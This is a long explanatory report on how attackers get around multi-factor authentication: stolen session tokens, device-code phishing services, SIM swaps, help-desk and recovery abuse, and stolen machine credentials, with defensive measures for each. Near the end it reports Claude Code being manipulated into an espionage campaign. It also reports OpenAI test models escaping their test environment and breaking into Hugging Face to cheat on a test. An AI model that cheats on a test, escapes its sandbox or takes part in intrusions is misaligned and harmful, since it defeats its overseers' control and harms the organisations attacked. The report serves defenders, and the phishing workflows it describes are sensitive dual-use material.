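The cookie count in SpyCloud's *2026 Identity Exposure Report* (2026) is the largest number but the least useful. It implies about 650 cookies per infection, but most cookies don't sign anyone in, since websites also use them for advertising and preferences. SpyCloud doesn't say how many still worked.

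Recorded Future's *2025 Identity Threat Landscape Report* gives a figure closer to what an attacker wants, 276 million credentials stolen with active cookies. That figure counts credentials rather than devices, and one device yielded 87 credentials on average. The report doesn't explain how the company knew that the cookies were active. About 15% of the credentials entered the company's database more than a month after the theft, when many of the sessions had presumably ended.

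The best figure for company accounts is probably the 1.17 million in Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* (2026). It covers devices from which an attacker could have taken both an employee's credentials and a session that had already passed the second factor. It is an upper limit on the number of usable logs, because some of those sessions would have expired before anyone tried them.

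The three companies roughly agree on the number of infected devices. Recorded Future says that the 276 million were 31% of the credentials it got from malware, so the total was about 890 million, or about 10 million devices at 87 credentials each. Flare says that logs with company credentials rose to about 11% of all logs, so its 1.17 million implies at least 10.6 million logs. SpyCloud's figure is 13.2 million. However, the companies probably collect many of the same logs, so their figures are not independent.

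It is less clear whether the problem is growing. SpyCloud counted 27% fewer infections than the 18 million it counted in 2024, and it credits police action for the drop. Recorded Future indexed 50% more stolen credentials in the second half of 2025 than in the first. Both findings can be true, because SpyCloud compares two years and Recorded Future compares two halves of one year. In May 2025 an international police operation took down more than 2,300 web domains belonging to LummaC2, the most widely used infostealer, and criminals moved to its competitors.

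SpyCloud also reports that 40% of infections were on devices with antivirus or similar software. We can't tell from this how well the software works without knowing how many uninfected devices also had it. For the same reason, the share of compromised accounts with MFA doesn't show how well MFA works. Recorded Future says that most infections occur on personal devices that people also use for work, and companies may be unable to protect these devices.

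### Replaying the token

The attacker replays a stolen token by sending a copy of it to the service from another machine. The service treats the attacker as a user who has already signed in, so it normally doesn't send a code or an approval request. The victim doesn't have to do anything, and the attacker doesn't need her phone or phone number.

A service can still detect suspicious activity, such as the same session appearing in two countries within an hour or a connection from a network known for attacks, and ask for a new sign-in. A company can refuse sessions from devices it doesn't manage. Many services also ask for a fresh check before a sensitive change, such as adding a second factor. But Ackerman and colleagues say persistent attackers could often get around detection of this kind.

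If the token in a purchased log has expired, the password may still work, but the buyer then has to get past the second factor by one of the other routes.

### Approving somebody else's device

Device-code phishing produces a new token instead of copying an old one. It abuses a sign-in method for equipment without a proper keyboard, such as televisions, printers and meeting-room screens. Normally it works like this:

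1. The screen asks the identity provider for a code and displays it with a web address.
2. An employee opens that address on her laptop, types in the code and signs in.
3. The provider asks her to confirm that she wants to sign in to the application.
4. The provider issues tokens to the screen, which has been waiting for her approval.

In a device-code attack, the attacker requests a sign-in code and sends it to an employee with a false reason for entering it, such as a shared document. When she enters it on the provider's genuine page, the provider issues the tokens to the attacker's computer. According to Microsoft, someone who is already signed in may only have to enter the code and confirm, without giving a password or second factor again.

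A passkey doesn't prevent device-code phishing. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) describes passkeys as protecting against lookalike addresses, but in this attack the employee signs in at the provider's real address, so the provider correctly accepts her passkey's signature. The signature proves that she is on the right site and has the right key, but doesn't show whether the device waiting for the tokens is hers.

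She is most likely to notice the attack on the confirmation page, which names the application she is about to sign in to. This warning is fairly weak because she came to the page intending to sign in. It is also a real Microsoft page, so checking the address, the usual advice against phishing, would only reassure her.

A device code lasts 15 minutes, so an attacker who put one in an email originally needed the victim to read the message and finish signing in before the code expired. Microsoft reports that a large campaign in 2026 solved this problem by requesting the code only when the victim clicked the link. The email could then sit unread for days, although the victim still had to finish signing in within 15 minutes of clicking.

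### EvilTokens and Kali365

Device-code phishing was at first used mainly for espionage. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes attacks since August 2024 on governments, non-governmental organisations and companies by a group that Microsoft linked, with moderate confidence, to Russian interests. Push Security, which sells protection against such attacks, calls EvilTokens the first reported criminal service for device-code phishing.

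EvilTokens appeared in February 2026. Customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). They got 44 themes for deceptive emails and an AI assistant that helped write them. The service's AI tools could also search a stolen mailbox for payments, work out who in the company could authorise them and suggest whom to impersonate. Microsoft told Greig that this work used to take criminals days or weeks, and that EvilTokens largely automated it within minutes.

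The tokens also gave intruders time to extend their access. Microsoft found that in some cases intruders registered a new device on the account within ten minutes, which gave them a longer-lasting kind of refresh token. Cisco Talos' *ARToken* describes a control panel, closely related to EvilTokens, that offers this device registration as a standard feature.

In September 2026, Microsoft used a US court order to seize 50 EvilTokens websites and disable another 150 domains. London police arrested two alleged operators, who were later released on bail. Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. SpyCloud contributed data on more than 8,700 compromised accounts to the operation, and *See No EvilTokens* (Daniel, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same data.

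The 12,000 inboxes attributed to EvilTokens over about seven months come to roughly 1,700 a month. Microsoft's estimate for Tycoon2FA, the largest relaying service, is equivalent to about 3,000 a month over a much longer period. Both counts include only the victims that investigators could identify, so EvilTokens was probably smaller than Tycoon2FA, but not by a factor of ten. The figures also work out to little more than one known inbox per organisation, which may be enough for payment fraud.

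Kali365 is a similar service that criminals mostly sold through Telegram. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026), a public warning from May, says that Kali365 first appeared in April 2026 and gave less skilled attackers AI-written emails, ready-made campaigns and a display for tracking victims. After the victim enters the code, the attacker can use her mail and files without a password or further MFA. The FBI doesn't say how many accounts Kali365 compromised. It describes the code as arriving in the email itself, so attackers may still have had the old problem with the 15-minute limit.

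#### How large was the surge?

Security companies report rapid growth in device-code phishing. Okta's *Device code phishing* cites a 15-fold increase that Push Security observed in attacks on Microsoft 365 users since the start of the year. The headline summary of *Phishing-as-a-Service Kits* (Arslan, 2026) gives a surge of 1,380%, which is also a rise to about 15 times the starting level. A technique that few criminals used in 2025 could easily grow this much and still be uncommon.

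The absolute counts are hard to compare. Barracuda's *The EvilTokens phishing kit is driving the surge* (2026) reports more than 7 million attacks in four weeks, while *OAuth Device Code Phishing Campaigns Surge with EvilTokens Toolkit* (Vekaria, Archa and colleagues, 2026) reports over 50,000 campaigns in about two months. An attack is presumably about one email, and a campaign could include any number of emails.

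The seven million attacks Barracuda counted over four weeks equal about 0.3% of the roughly 2.7 billion phishing emails Microsoft detected in April 2026, though the two companies protect different customers. Microsoft also said that device-code phishing had not reached the scale of other email threats in the first quarter. Even if all 12,000 known inbox break-ins had happened during Barracuda's four weeks, there would have been fewer than one for every 500 attacks.

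Some of the growth probably came from attackers who used to run relaying sites. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* reports strong similarities between old Tycoon2FA campaigns and newer device-code ones, including in how they avoid security scanners. By June 2026, Microsoft's count of Tycoon2FA messages was 92% below its average for the second half of 2025, and no single service had replaced it at a similar scale. So device-code phishing may have attracted some of Tycoon2FA's customers without making up for the lost volume.

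### What each route requires

A purchased log and a device code can lead to the same mailbox, but they make very different demands on the attacker:

| Requirement | Malware or a purchased log | Device-code phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Has run malware at some earlier time | Must enter a code and approve the sign-in |
| Contact during the attack | None | A message that deceives the victim |
| Second factor | Already passed | Passed during the attack, or already passed |
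| Time limit | The remaining life of the token | 15 minutes from the request for a code |
| Infrastructure | A seller of logs, or a way to spread malware | A way to send the code and a computer waiting for the tokens |
| Choice of victim | Only people whose devices are infected | Anyone the attacker can reach, if the provider allows device codes |

Neither stolen session tokens nor device-code phishing requires the victim's password or control of her phone number. Someone who buys a log of stolen tokens doesn't have to deceive anyone, because whoever spread the malware has already done so. But the buyer can use only the accounts that are for sale and has to reach them before the sessions end. Someone who wants to enter a particular company may find device-code phishing more practical, if at least one employee falls for it.

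Software can automate most of the steps in either case. EvilTokens automated the request for the code, the wait for approval and much of the mailbox search, but a person still had to enter the code.

### Shorter sessions, bound tokens and blocked codes

Companies can already shorten sessions, and Recorded Future recommends this for high-risk applications. If sessions have a fixed length and thefts happen at random times during them, a stolen cookie stays valid for half the session length on average, which is 15 days for a 30-day session and 6 hours for a 12-hour one. Logs often go on sale within hours, so a buyer would frequently be too late to use a cookie from a 12-hour session but would have plenty of time to use one from a 30-day session.

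Short sessions make people sign in more often, which annoys them and gives attackers more chances to imitate a sign-in that users expect. Short sessions also help less while malware remains on the device, because it can copy the next session cookie.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a draft web standard, addresses copying more directly. When the user signs in, the browser creates a pair of keys and stores the private one in a security chip designed not to release it. The service then issues short-lived cookies. To get a new one, the browser has to prove it still has the private key. A thief can copy the current cookie but can't renew it from another machine, so the copy soon stops working.

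DBSC went from trials to ordinary use in 2026. Ackerman and colleagues announced it in April for Chrome 146 on Windows. By late May it was on by default for Google accounts in that browser, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Google says session theft has fallen significantly for sessions that DBSC protects, but doesn't give a number.

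Other services are adopting it more slowly. The security company Report URI has offered DBSC at every login since 1 September 2026. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) reports that about three weeks later, 67.7% of the company's active sessions were using it, while the rest still relied on ordinary cookies. Report URI's customers are mostly developers and security professionals, so the share could be quite different elsewhere. Chrome was still extending support to Macs in stages. *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the web-hosting company Vercel was also introducing DBSC in November.

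Session binding has two limits that matter for companies. Signing in once at an identity provider usually opens sessions at many other services, and binding the first session doesn't bind the rest. Ackerman and colleagues say that Google is working on this. Malware that stays on the device may also be able to use the session there without copying anything.

Binding tokens to a device doesn't solve device-code phishing, because the provider issues the tokens to the attacker's device and would bind them to that device.

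Blocking device codes is much simpler. Microsoft recommends that companies block them wherever possible, and its business customers can already do this in their access policies. The provider then refuses to issue tokens through a device code, even if an employee follows every instruction in the attacker's message. The FBI gives the same advice, but suggests first checking which equipment depends on the codes.

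Most employees never need to sign in to a television, so the rule should cause them little inconvenience. Some Microsoft Teams meeting-room equipment does need device codes, and Microsoft advises limiting the exception to those devices' accounts, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026). An attacker could still try to deceive whoever looks after the equipment, but a meeting room's account is unlikely to be authorized to pay invoices.

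## SIM swapping, help desks and account recovery

The attacks described so far leave the victim's second factor in place, so at some point the attacker needs her to approve a request, pass on a code or sign in. An attacker who can get the factor replaced doesn't have to defeat it. Services must allow replacements because people lose their phones. As an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine points out, the stronger a company's main factor is, the more its security depends on how it restores access for employees who lose that factor.

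### Moving the phone number

In a SIM swap, the attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. Her calls and texts, including any login codes, then go to the attacker, and her phone loses service. Passkeys and authenticator apps are unaffected because they depend on keys stored on her phone, not on her number.

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) tested how easily five US carriers would move a customer's number to a new SIM card. Researchers at Princeton University opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten with each carrier, and used each one for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service to request the swaps. They played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number, so they answered most security questions wrongly or said they had forgotten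 the answers. The carriers moved the number in 39 of the 50 calls.

| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | What the caller got right |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Nothing |
| US Mobile | 3 | Nothing |

AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon first asked callers for the account's PIN. If a caller couldn't give it, the carriers asked easier questions about the last payment or recently dialled numbers, and one right answer was enough to pass, however many the caller had got wrong. Outsiders can influence both payment and call records, so neither proves who is calling.

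At Tracfone and US Mobile, the callers never answered a question correctly. They succeeded nine times because the representative skipped the check and the carriers' software allowed the swap anyway. Some representatives also gave parts of the answers as hints. One at AT&T told the caller whether each guess at a date was closer.

The test covered only prepaid accounts, which made up about 21% of US mobile connections at the time. The researchers also tried one contract account at each of three carriers and saw tentative signs of stricter checks. The results are also old. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

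How much damage a swap does depends on which services trust the number. Lee and colleagues also examined 145 websites that offered text-message codes, and found 17 where controlling the phone number was enough to take over an account. Those sites used text messages both as the second factor and to reset a forgotten password. If P means knowing the password and S means controlling the phone number, the attacker needs

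(P or S) and S = S

so the two factors amount to one.

In January 2024, attackers took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. The SEC later said that the attackers had gained control of the phone number attached to the account, in an apparent SIM swap, and used it to reset the password. An Alabama man pleaded guilty to his part in the scheme. He had used a fake identity card to get a replacement SIM card at a phone shop.

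The SEC's X account had no MFA when it was attacked. SEC staff had asked X to turn it off in July 2023 after they had trouble signing in, and nobody turned it back on until after the attack. An authenticator app might well have stopped the attackers, but text-message codes probably wouldn't have, since they would have gone to the attackers' SIM card.

### Complaints since the carrier rules

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules in November 2023 requiring carriers to authenticate customers more securely, according to Lee and colleagues' project website. When the FCC began work on the rules in 2021, its acting chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, said the Princeton researchers had found that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed. Her statement overgeneralizes the result, which covered only prepaid accounts at five carriers.

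The newest complaint figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts reports to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center:

| Year | SIM swap complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | about $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | about $26,500 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | about $17,900 |

Losses from SIM swapping fell by 64% in two years, while reported losses from all internet crime rose by about two-thirds. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because better checks at the carriers should mainly reduce the number of swaps, and complaints fell by only 10%. Most of the improvement came from smaller losses per victim, perhaps because fewer valuable accounts now rely on text messages or because a few very large thefts inflated the 2023 total. Repeating the Princeton test would be a much better way to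 find out whether the rules work.

The figures also leave out people who never complained to the FBI, and some victims may have reported the resulting theft as a different crime. Even so, SIM swapping seems to be a small part of the problem. The FBI received about 4,700 complaints in 2025 about account takeovers, which it associates with criminals posing as banks' support staff. Those victims lost $359.7 million, about 20 times the losses from SIM swaps.

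### Asking the help desk

Like phone company staff, a company's help desk staff may have to decide from a phone call whether a stranger is who they claim to be, in this case an employee. CyberMaterial (2023) reports that between 29 July and 19 August 2023, attackers manipulated service desk staff at several US customers of Okta into resetting every second factor on the accounts of highly privileged users.

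TechRadar's *Okta warns scammers are going after super admin privileges* reports that the attackers already had the usernames and passwords, so only MFA kept them out. Once the help desk had removed the victim's old factors, the victim's phone or security key no longer protected the account, and the attackers didn't need the victim to approve anything.

The accounts' owners could also reset or remove other people's factors and give other accounts more privileges, so after one successful call an intruder might not need to make another. Computer Weekly reports that the intruders used these powers to reach other applications as well.

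CyberMaterial attributes the campaign to Muddled Libra, a group that overlaps with Scattered Spider, whose members are known for this kind of call. Okta did not name the attackers. According to TechRadar, press outlets made the link because the attackers used a phishing kit associated with Muddled Libra. The attribution is plausible, but other criminals can buy the same kit.

### What a mailbox can recover

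Many services let users replace a lost factor without speaking to anyone. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) reviews the help pages of 1,303 websites that offer MFA. The most common ways to recover an account were contacting support (38% of the sites) and entering a backup code (35%). About a quarter of the sites published nothing about recovery. Although 179 sites accepted hardware tokens at sign-in, none offered them for recovery.

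The researchers tested account recovery in practice by opening accounts at 71 sites in August and September 2022. They turned on MFA, waited a week and then acted as users who had lost both their phone and any backup codes. They regained access to 37 accounts (52%), lost 30 and got no reply about the other four. For 26 of the 37, access to the account's email inbox was enough.

The 26 seem to include six accounts whose second factor was already a code sent by email, so email access replaced nothing there. Without those six, email access replaced a different factor at about 20 of 65 sites, or 31%. The researchers knew their own passwords. An intruder with access to the mailbox might not, but many sites also reset passwords by email.

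Four sites restored access immediately without asking anything further. Ten let the researchers back in because they knew facts about the account, such as when they had created it or where they usually signed in. Many such facts are public or can be found in the mailbox. Two sites assumed that a company owned the account and asked its "owner" to approve the user's request. The owner and user had the same email address, so the researchers could approve the request themselves.

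The sites had no common policy. Some argued that restoring a barely used account would do no harm, and others that losing one would do no harm. The accounts' lack of use is the main reason for caution about the results, since a site might be stricter with an account that holds years of data or money. Thirteen sites asked for sensitive documents, such as an identity card or a bank receipt. The researchers refused to provide them, so it is not known how carefully those sites would have checked them.

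Most people probably have a recovery email address or phone number. Of the 94 Google users Büttner and Gruschka surveyed, 76 had a recovery email address and 64 a recovery phone number.

### Storm-2949 and the reset page

Companies also offer password resets online, and these usually ask for a second factor. That doesn't help if the employee supplies it for someone else. In May 2026, Microsoft described how a group it calls Storm-2949 used this weakness to take over accounts at one organisation:

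1. The attacker started a password reset in an employee's name.
2. The identity provider asked the employee to confirm the reset, and the attacker persuaded her to approve.
3. The attacker set a new password and deleted her phone numbers, email addresses and authenticator app from the account.
4. The provider, finding no second factor, asked for a new one, and the attacker registered an app on their own phone.

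The employee was locked out, and the attacker could sign in at any time. The attack doesn't require a stolen password, because the reset supplies a new one.

Microsoft has high confidence in this reconstruction but doesn't report exactly what the attacker told the victims. It describes a call from someone posing as IT support as an example of how such an attack might work. The victims included IT staff and senior managers, and the group later took over three more accounts in the same way. The group retrieved dozens of company secrets from one store within four minutes of turning to it. These included database passwords that gave it further access without any employee's second factor.

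Okta has tracked a similar attacker since at least June 2026. The attacker first checks whether a company's reset page is open to the public and which factors it accepts. If any can be phished, the attacker phones an employee while requesting the reset and asks them to read out a code or accept a request. The attacker can also choose which factor the page asks for, and picks the weakest. Okta hasn't seen this attacker use a phishing site.

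### Adding a factor under cover of a passkey

An attacker can leave the victim's factor in place if the account will accept another one. In September 2026, Microsoft described a campaign, active since May, in which callers posing as the IT help desk told employees that they urgently needed to update a passkey or other sign-in setting. The calls often came to employees' personal phones. The update was usually an excuse to get the employee onto a relaying site or through a device-code sign-in.

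Either trick gave the attackers a session, which might end within hours. To keep their access, they registered their own phone number, authenticator app or source of one-time codes. In one log that Microsoft published, the new factor appeared less than three minutes after the employee last authenticated with her own app. In another case, the attackers returned several days later and passed MFA with an app they had registered earlier.

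An attacker who has registered a factor has to start again if the company resets the password, ends every session and removes that factor. But the company has to notice the intrusion first, and an employee who follows the link on her personal phone may leave no trace in her employer's security software. Microsoft reports that her memory of the call is sometimes the only evidence of how the intrusion began.

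In a related campaign that Okta described in July 2026, a false site took the employee through meaningless steps that looked like passkey registration. Okta believes, probably correctly, that the attacker used this time to register their own passkey on her real account, though it didn't observe a compromise directly. That passkey would let the attacker sign in as her. Microsoft emails users when someone adds a passkey, but an employee who thinks she has just created one has no reason to be alarmed by the email.

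The excuse was well timed because Microsoft's customers have been able to prompt employees to register passkeys at sign-in since May 2026, so many people were expecting a message like this.

### Calls, documents and web forms

These routes all end with the attacker controlling a factor, but they differ in whom the attacker has to persuade and in whether anything has to happen in person:

| Route | Whom the attacker must persuade | What else it needs | What a web form can do |
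|---|---|---|---|
| SIM swap by phone | The carrier's representative | A SIM card | Use the texted code afterwards |
| SIM swap in a shop | The shop's staff | A SIM card and usually a false identity document | Use the texted code afterwards |
| SIM swap by an insider | A carrier employee willing to help | A SIM card | Use the texted code afterwards |
| Help-desk reset | The help desk | Usually the password, sometimes an identity document | Register the new factor |
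| Password reset with approvals | The victim | A reset page open to outsiders | Everything except the approval |
| Recovery by email | Often nobody, sometimes support staff by email | Control of the mailbox | Often everything |
| Adding a factor after phishing | The victim | A session, and sometimes a fresh check | Register the new factor |

The insider row is based on press reports, cited by Lee and colleagues, that criminals had recruited phone company employees. A corrupt employee can bypass the carrier's checks, but the attacker has to find and pay one. Many phones accept a downloaded SIM, called an eSIM, which removes the need for a physical card, but someone still has to get past the carrier's check.

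Email recovery is the only route in the table that often doesn't require the attacker to persuade anyone. The attacker first needs access to the mailbox, perhaps through a stolen session token. A token that opens only a personal mailbox can therefore be much more valuable than the mail in it, because it may also let the attacker into accounts that have their own second factor.

### Making factors harder to replace

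The most obvious defence is to check identities better. Deepwatch, a security company, recommends that help desks see the caller on video or call back on a number held by the human resources department. Calling back is inexpensive and stops someone who merely claims to be the employee, but it fails if the attacker has already taken over the employee's number. Video is less convincing now that AI can imitate faces and voices. Okta suggests requiring a government identity document and a check that a live person is presenting it. But staff can accept a false card even when its holder is standing in front of them, as the SEC case showed.

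Better training helps less if staff can still skip the identity check. Lee and colleagues recommend that carriers hide customers' details from representatives until the customer passes the check, and add technical safeguards against skipping it. Company help desks could do the same.

Delays give the real owner time to object. Lee and colleagues suggest that, after failed checks, carriers wait 24 hours before a SIM swap and warn the customer in the meantime. Three of the sites that Amft and colleagues tested waited between 3 and 14 days before turning off MFA, and emailed several warnings. The warnings would do little against an attacker who controls the mailbox and can delete them. A company would also struggle to make an employee with a broken phone wait two weeks.

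Alerts have a similar weakness if they go only to the user, as the false passkey registration shows. A user whom the attacker has just deceived over the phone is less likely than a security team to question a second phone on the account. Microsoft advises companies to alert on every password or MFA reset by the help desk, and to investigate new factors added after an unusual sign-in.

The strongest defence is to require a phishing-resistant factor before anyone can add or change a sign-in factor. An attacker with a stolen session would then need the employee's passkey or security key to register a phone. Microsoft also recommends requiring a fresh sign-in each time and allowing registration only from managed devices or known locations.

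The rule also has to cover people who don't yet have a strong factor. Okta's strictest arrangement gives new employees a security key that the company has already registered. A looser one lets them use weaker factors for their first few days if they are on a trusted network. This exception leaves a gap, but a caller on another continent would find it hard to exploit.

It also raises the risk of locking people out. In Büttner and Gruschka's survey, 10 of 94 Google accounts and 17 of 91 Apple accounts could become inaccessible if their owner lost a single means of access, nearly always a phone. Okta's solution is to register strong factors on at least two devices, such as a laptop and a phone, so that either can authorise a replacement for the other. The company can then remove the "forgot password" link from its public sign-in page. Someone who loses both devices will still have to convince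 help desk staff of their identity, but the staff should get far fewer of these calls and can spend longer on each.

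## How AI-driven intrusions of 2025 and 2026 got their access

Many of a company's accounts belong to software rather than people, so they have no employee to deceive and no second factor to replace. The best-documented AI-driven intrusions of 2025 and 2026 mostly used accounts like these, or got in through software flaws without signing in.

### Signing in as software

Suppose an outside firm backs up a company's email. The backup program has to read every mailbox overnight, when nobody is awake to approve a request on a phone. An administrator therefore authorises the program once, and it then signs in with a machine credential, such as a secret string, a key or a certificate. Microsoft calls the program's sign-in identity a service principal.

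The company could require a second secret, but the program would have to keep it somewhere it can read, probably next to the first, so a thief who copied one would copy both. An employee's phone helps because it is separate from her password, but a program usually has nothing similar. A key inside a security chip is harder to copy than a secret string, but it is still a single factor.

In October 2026, attackers targeted customers of ConnectWise, which sells IT management software. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that they used stolen credentials for ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which protects data in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, to enter systems where customers had installed the app. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes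 the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which a company authorises someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses. A Chinese developer published it in July 2026. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), the operator supplies a target and an objective. A planning agent then picks each step, and other agents run the tools and add their findings to a shared record. The developer stopped publishing the code in October, after criminals and spies had begun using it, but many copies were already circulating.

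Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports Microsoft's account that the group used ARTEX to "reach" over 2,250 tenants, trying to sign in 2,900 times a minute. A tenant is one organisation's separate part of Microsoft's cloud. "Reach" could mean that the group got into all of these tenants or only tried to, so the figure isn't a reliable count of victims.

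Greig's article doesn't mention MFA or explain how the group stole the credentials. MFA on the customers' employee accounts, even with passkeys, would not have stopped the backup app from signing in. MFA at ConnectWise might have helped if the group stole the credentials through an employee's account there.

It is also unclear how much of the work people did. Microsoft says that ARTEX can run an attack from start to finish with little human involvement. Huntress, a security company with its own data on the attack, describes scripted tools and an operator who steered them in *AI, Scripts, Operator*, and considers this consistent with Microsoft's account. Both descriptions can be right, because an agent can write and run scripts while a person chooses the targets. The attack's speed alone is weak evidence of AI, since an ordinary script can also make 2,900 attempts a minute.

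#### Two service principals in Azure

In early June 2026, attackers used machine credentials to destroy data. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) links the attack to JADEPUFFER, a group Microsoft tracks as Storm-3168. The attackers controlled two service principals in the same tenant of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026) begins its account with both principals already compromised, so it is unclear how the attackers first got in.

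One principal explored for nearly 16 hours, performing more than 300 read operations. The other then carried out more than 150 destructive or credential-collecting operations in 35 minutes. These included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, and the attackers deleted most of those accounts. Every attempt to delete a database failed because the attackers used an unsupported version of the database management interface.

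A service principal has no phone to receive a second-factor request, so these operations would not have faced one. The published description doesn't establish what people did during the 18 hours. The long exploration and short burst of destruction could have come from an agent working alone or from one that waited for a person's permission.

#### Secrets in public code

Some attackers get machine credentials without breaking in anywhere, because developers leave credentials in code they publish. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications, which are programs that a user or administrator has authorised to access data. Anyone with such a secret may be able to sign in as the application. The attackers' agents then used the applications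 to act inside the organisations that had authorised them.

This route needs no live victim, phone number or false website. The attacker has to find the secret before somebody revokes it, and the application must have access to something useful. For years, simple programs have searched public code for secrets. Agents presumably have an advantage because they can read the surrounding code to work out what a secret gives access to, then use the secret.

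### Permissions, network rules and rotation

Without a second factor, a company has to limit what a stolen machine credential can do, where it works and how long it lasts.

Permissions determine what the program can do after it signs in. Microsoft reports that Storm-2949, the group that persuaded employees to approve password resets, tried to add its own credentials to a service principal, which would have let it return without the employees' accounts. This part of the attack failed because the group lacked the necessary permissions.

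In the Storm-3168 attack, by contrast, one principal evidently had permission to delete most of the storage accounts it targeted. A company can deny that permission to a program that only needs to read data. A backup program is harder to restrict because it has to read nearly everything, but it shouldn't normally need to create administrators.

A network rule can make a credential work only from certain addresses. If a backup firm always connects from the same few servers, its customers could refuse connections from anywhere else, as long as their identity provider offers such a rule for outside applications. A list of permitted addresses works better here than a list of blocked ones. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes an ARTEX operator who used more than 220 network addresses against a single target. Almost every request came from a different address, so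 blocking each one after an attack would achieve little.

But a network rule fails if the attacker uses the credential from the machine where it belongs. The same operator stole a token from one program in a company's cloud and used it to create more powerful programs there. Those programs collected further tokens, one of which led to control of the whole cluster of machines. Tighter permissions on the first token would probably have stopped this even though the attacker was already inside.

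Rotation means replacing credentials regularly, so that old copies stop working. Suppose thefts happen at random times during a credential's life, and the attacker starts immediately and needs h hours to finish. If the credential lasts L hours, the share of thefts that rotation defeats is

share defeated = min(1, h / L)

IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) reports that Storm-0940 sometimes went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in less than three hours. If an attacker needs three hours, rotation defeats

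every 90 days: 3 / 2,160 ≈ 0.14%

every day: 3 / 24 = 12.5%

every hour: 100%

The last figure assumes that the attacker can't renew the credential. Rotation works much better against a secret that has been in public code for a year, because the company will probably have replaced it before anyone finds it. Rotation does little once an intruder has added another credential, and IntelFusions describes adding one as part of Storm-0940's usual method.

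Companies can also avoid storing long-lived secrets. For example, a cloud service can trust a company's build system, which automatically tests and deploys new code, and issue it a temporary credential for each job. The operator that McCarthy and Ramati describe got around this arrangement too. The operator used stolen credentials for the company's code repositories to add code that made the build system use its cloud access. This step didn't require a permanent cloud secret, because anyone who could change the code could use the build system's access.

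### In through a flaw

In other cases, AI models got in through software flaws and then collected credentials. The first large campaign of this kind to become public was GTG-1002, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Some attempts succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

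Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how Claude looked for flaws in the targets' systems and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it gathered credentials from internal services and configuration files and tried them on other systems. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the use of stolen credentials.

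Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these logins required a second factor. Many probably didn't, because credentials in configuration files are usually for software rather than people. Claude also sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, so its operators had to check its results.

JADEPUFFER's first known attack also began with a flaw, in this case a known one in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. According to the security company Sysdig, whose findings The Hacker News summarises, an agent broke in through the flaw, collected credentials, moved to other systems, encrypted configuration data, deleted the original database tables and left a ransom note. Sysdig calls this the first ransomware operation that a language model helped run from start to finish.

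An attacker who exploits such a flaw bypasses the sign-in page, so MFA there can't stop the entry. MFA could still stop some later steps if the agent tried a stolen employee password on a system that required a second factor. It is unclear from the summary of Sysdig's findings whether this happened. Sysdig describes the target as neglected and the individual techniques as neither new nor sophisticated, so the agent may have had few difficult barriers to get past.

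#### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI was testing two of its newer models with their safeguards deliberately relaxed, and the models tried to cheat by getting the test answers from Hugging Face's systems. McKerchar's *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, a commentary from the security company Sophos, says that they escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then combined stolen credentials with further flaws to reach Hugging Face's live systems.

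McKerchar doesn't mention MFA or say whose credentials the models used, or whether those credentials belonged to people or software. The case shows that models can find and use credentials without a person directing each step, but it doesn't show that they can get past a second factor. People set up the test and relaxed the safeguards, but they didn't choose the target.

### Agents at the sign-in page

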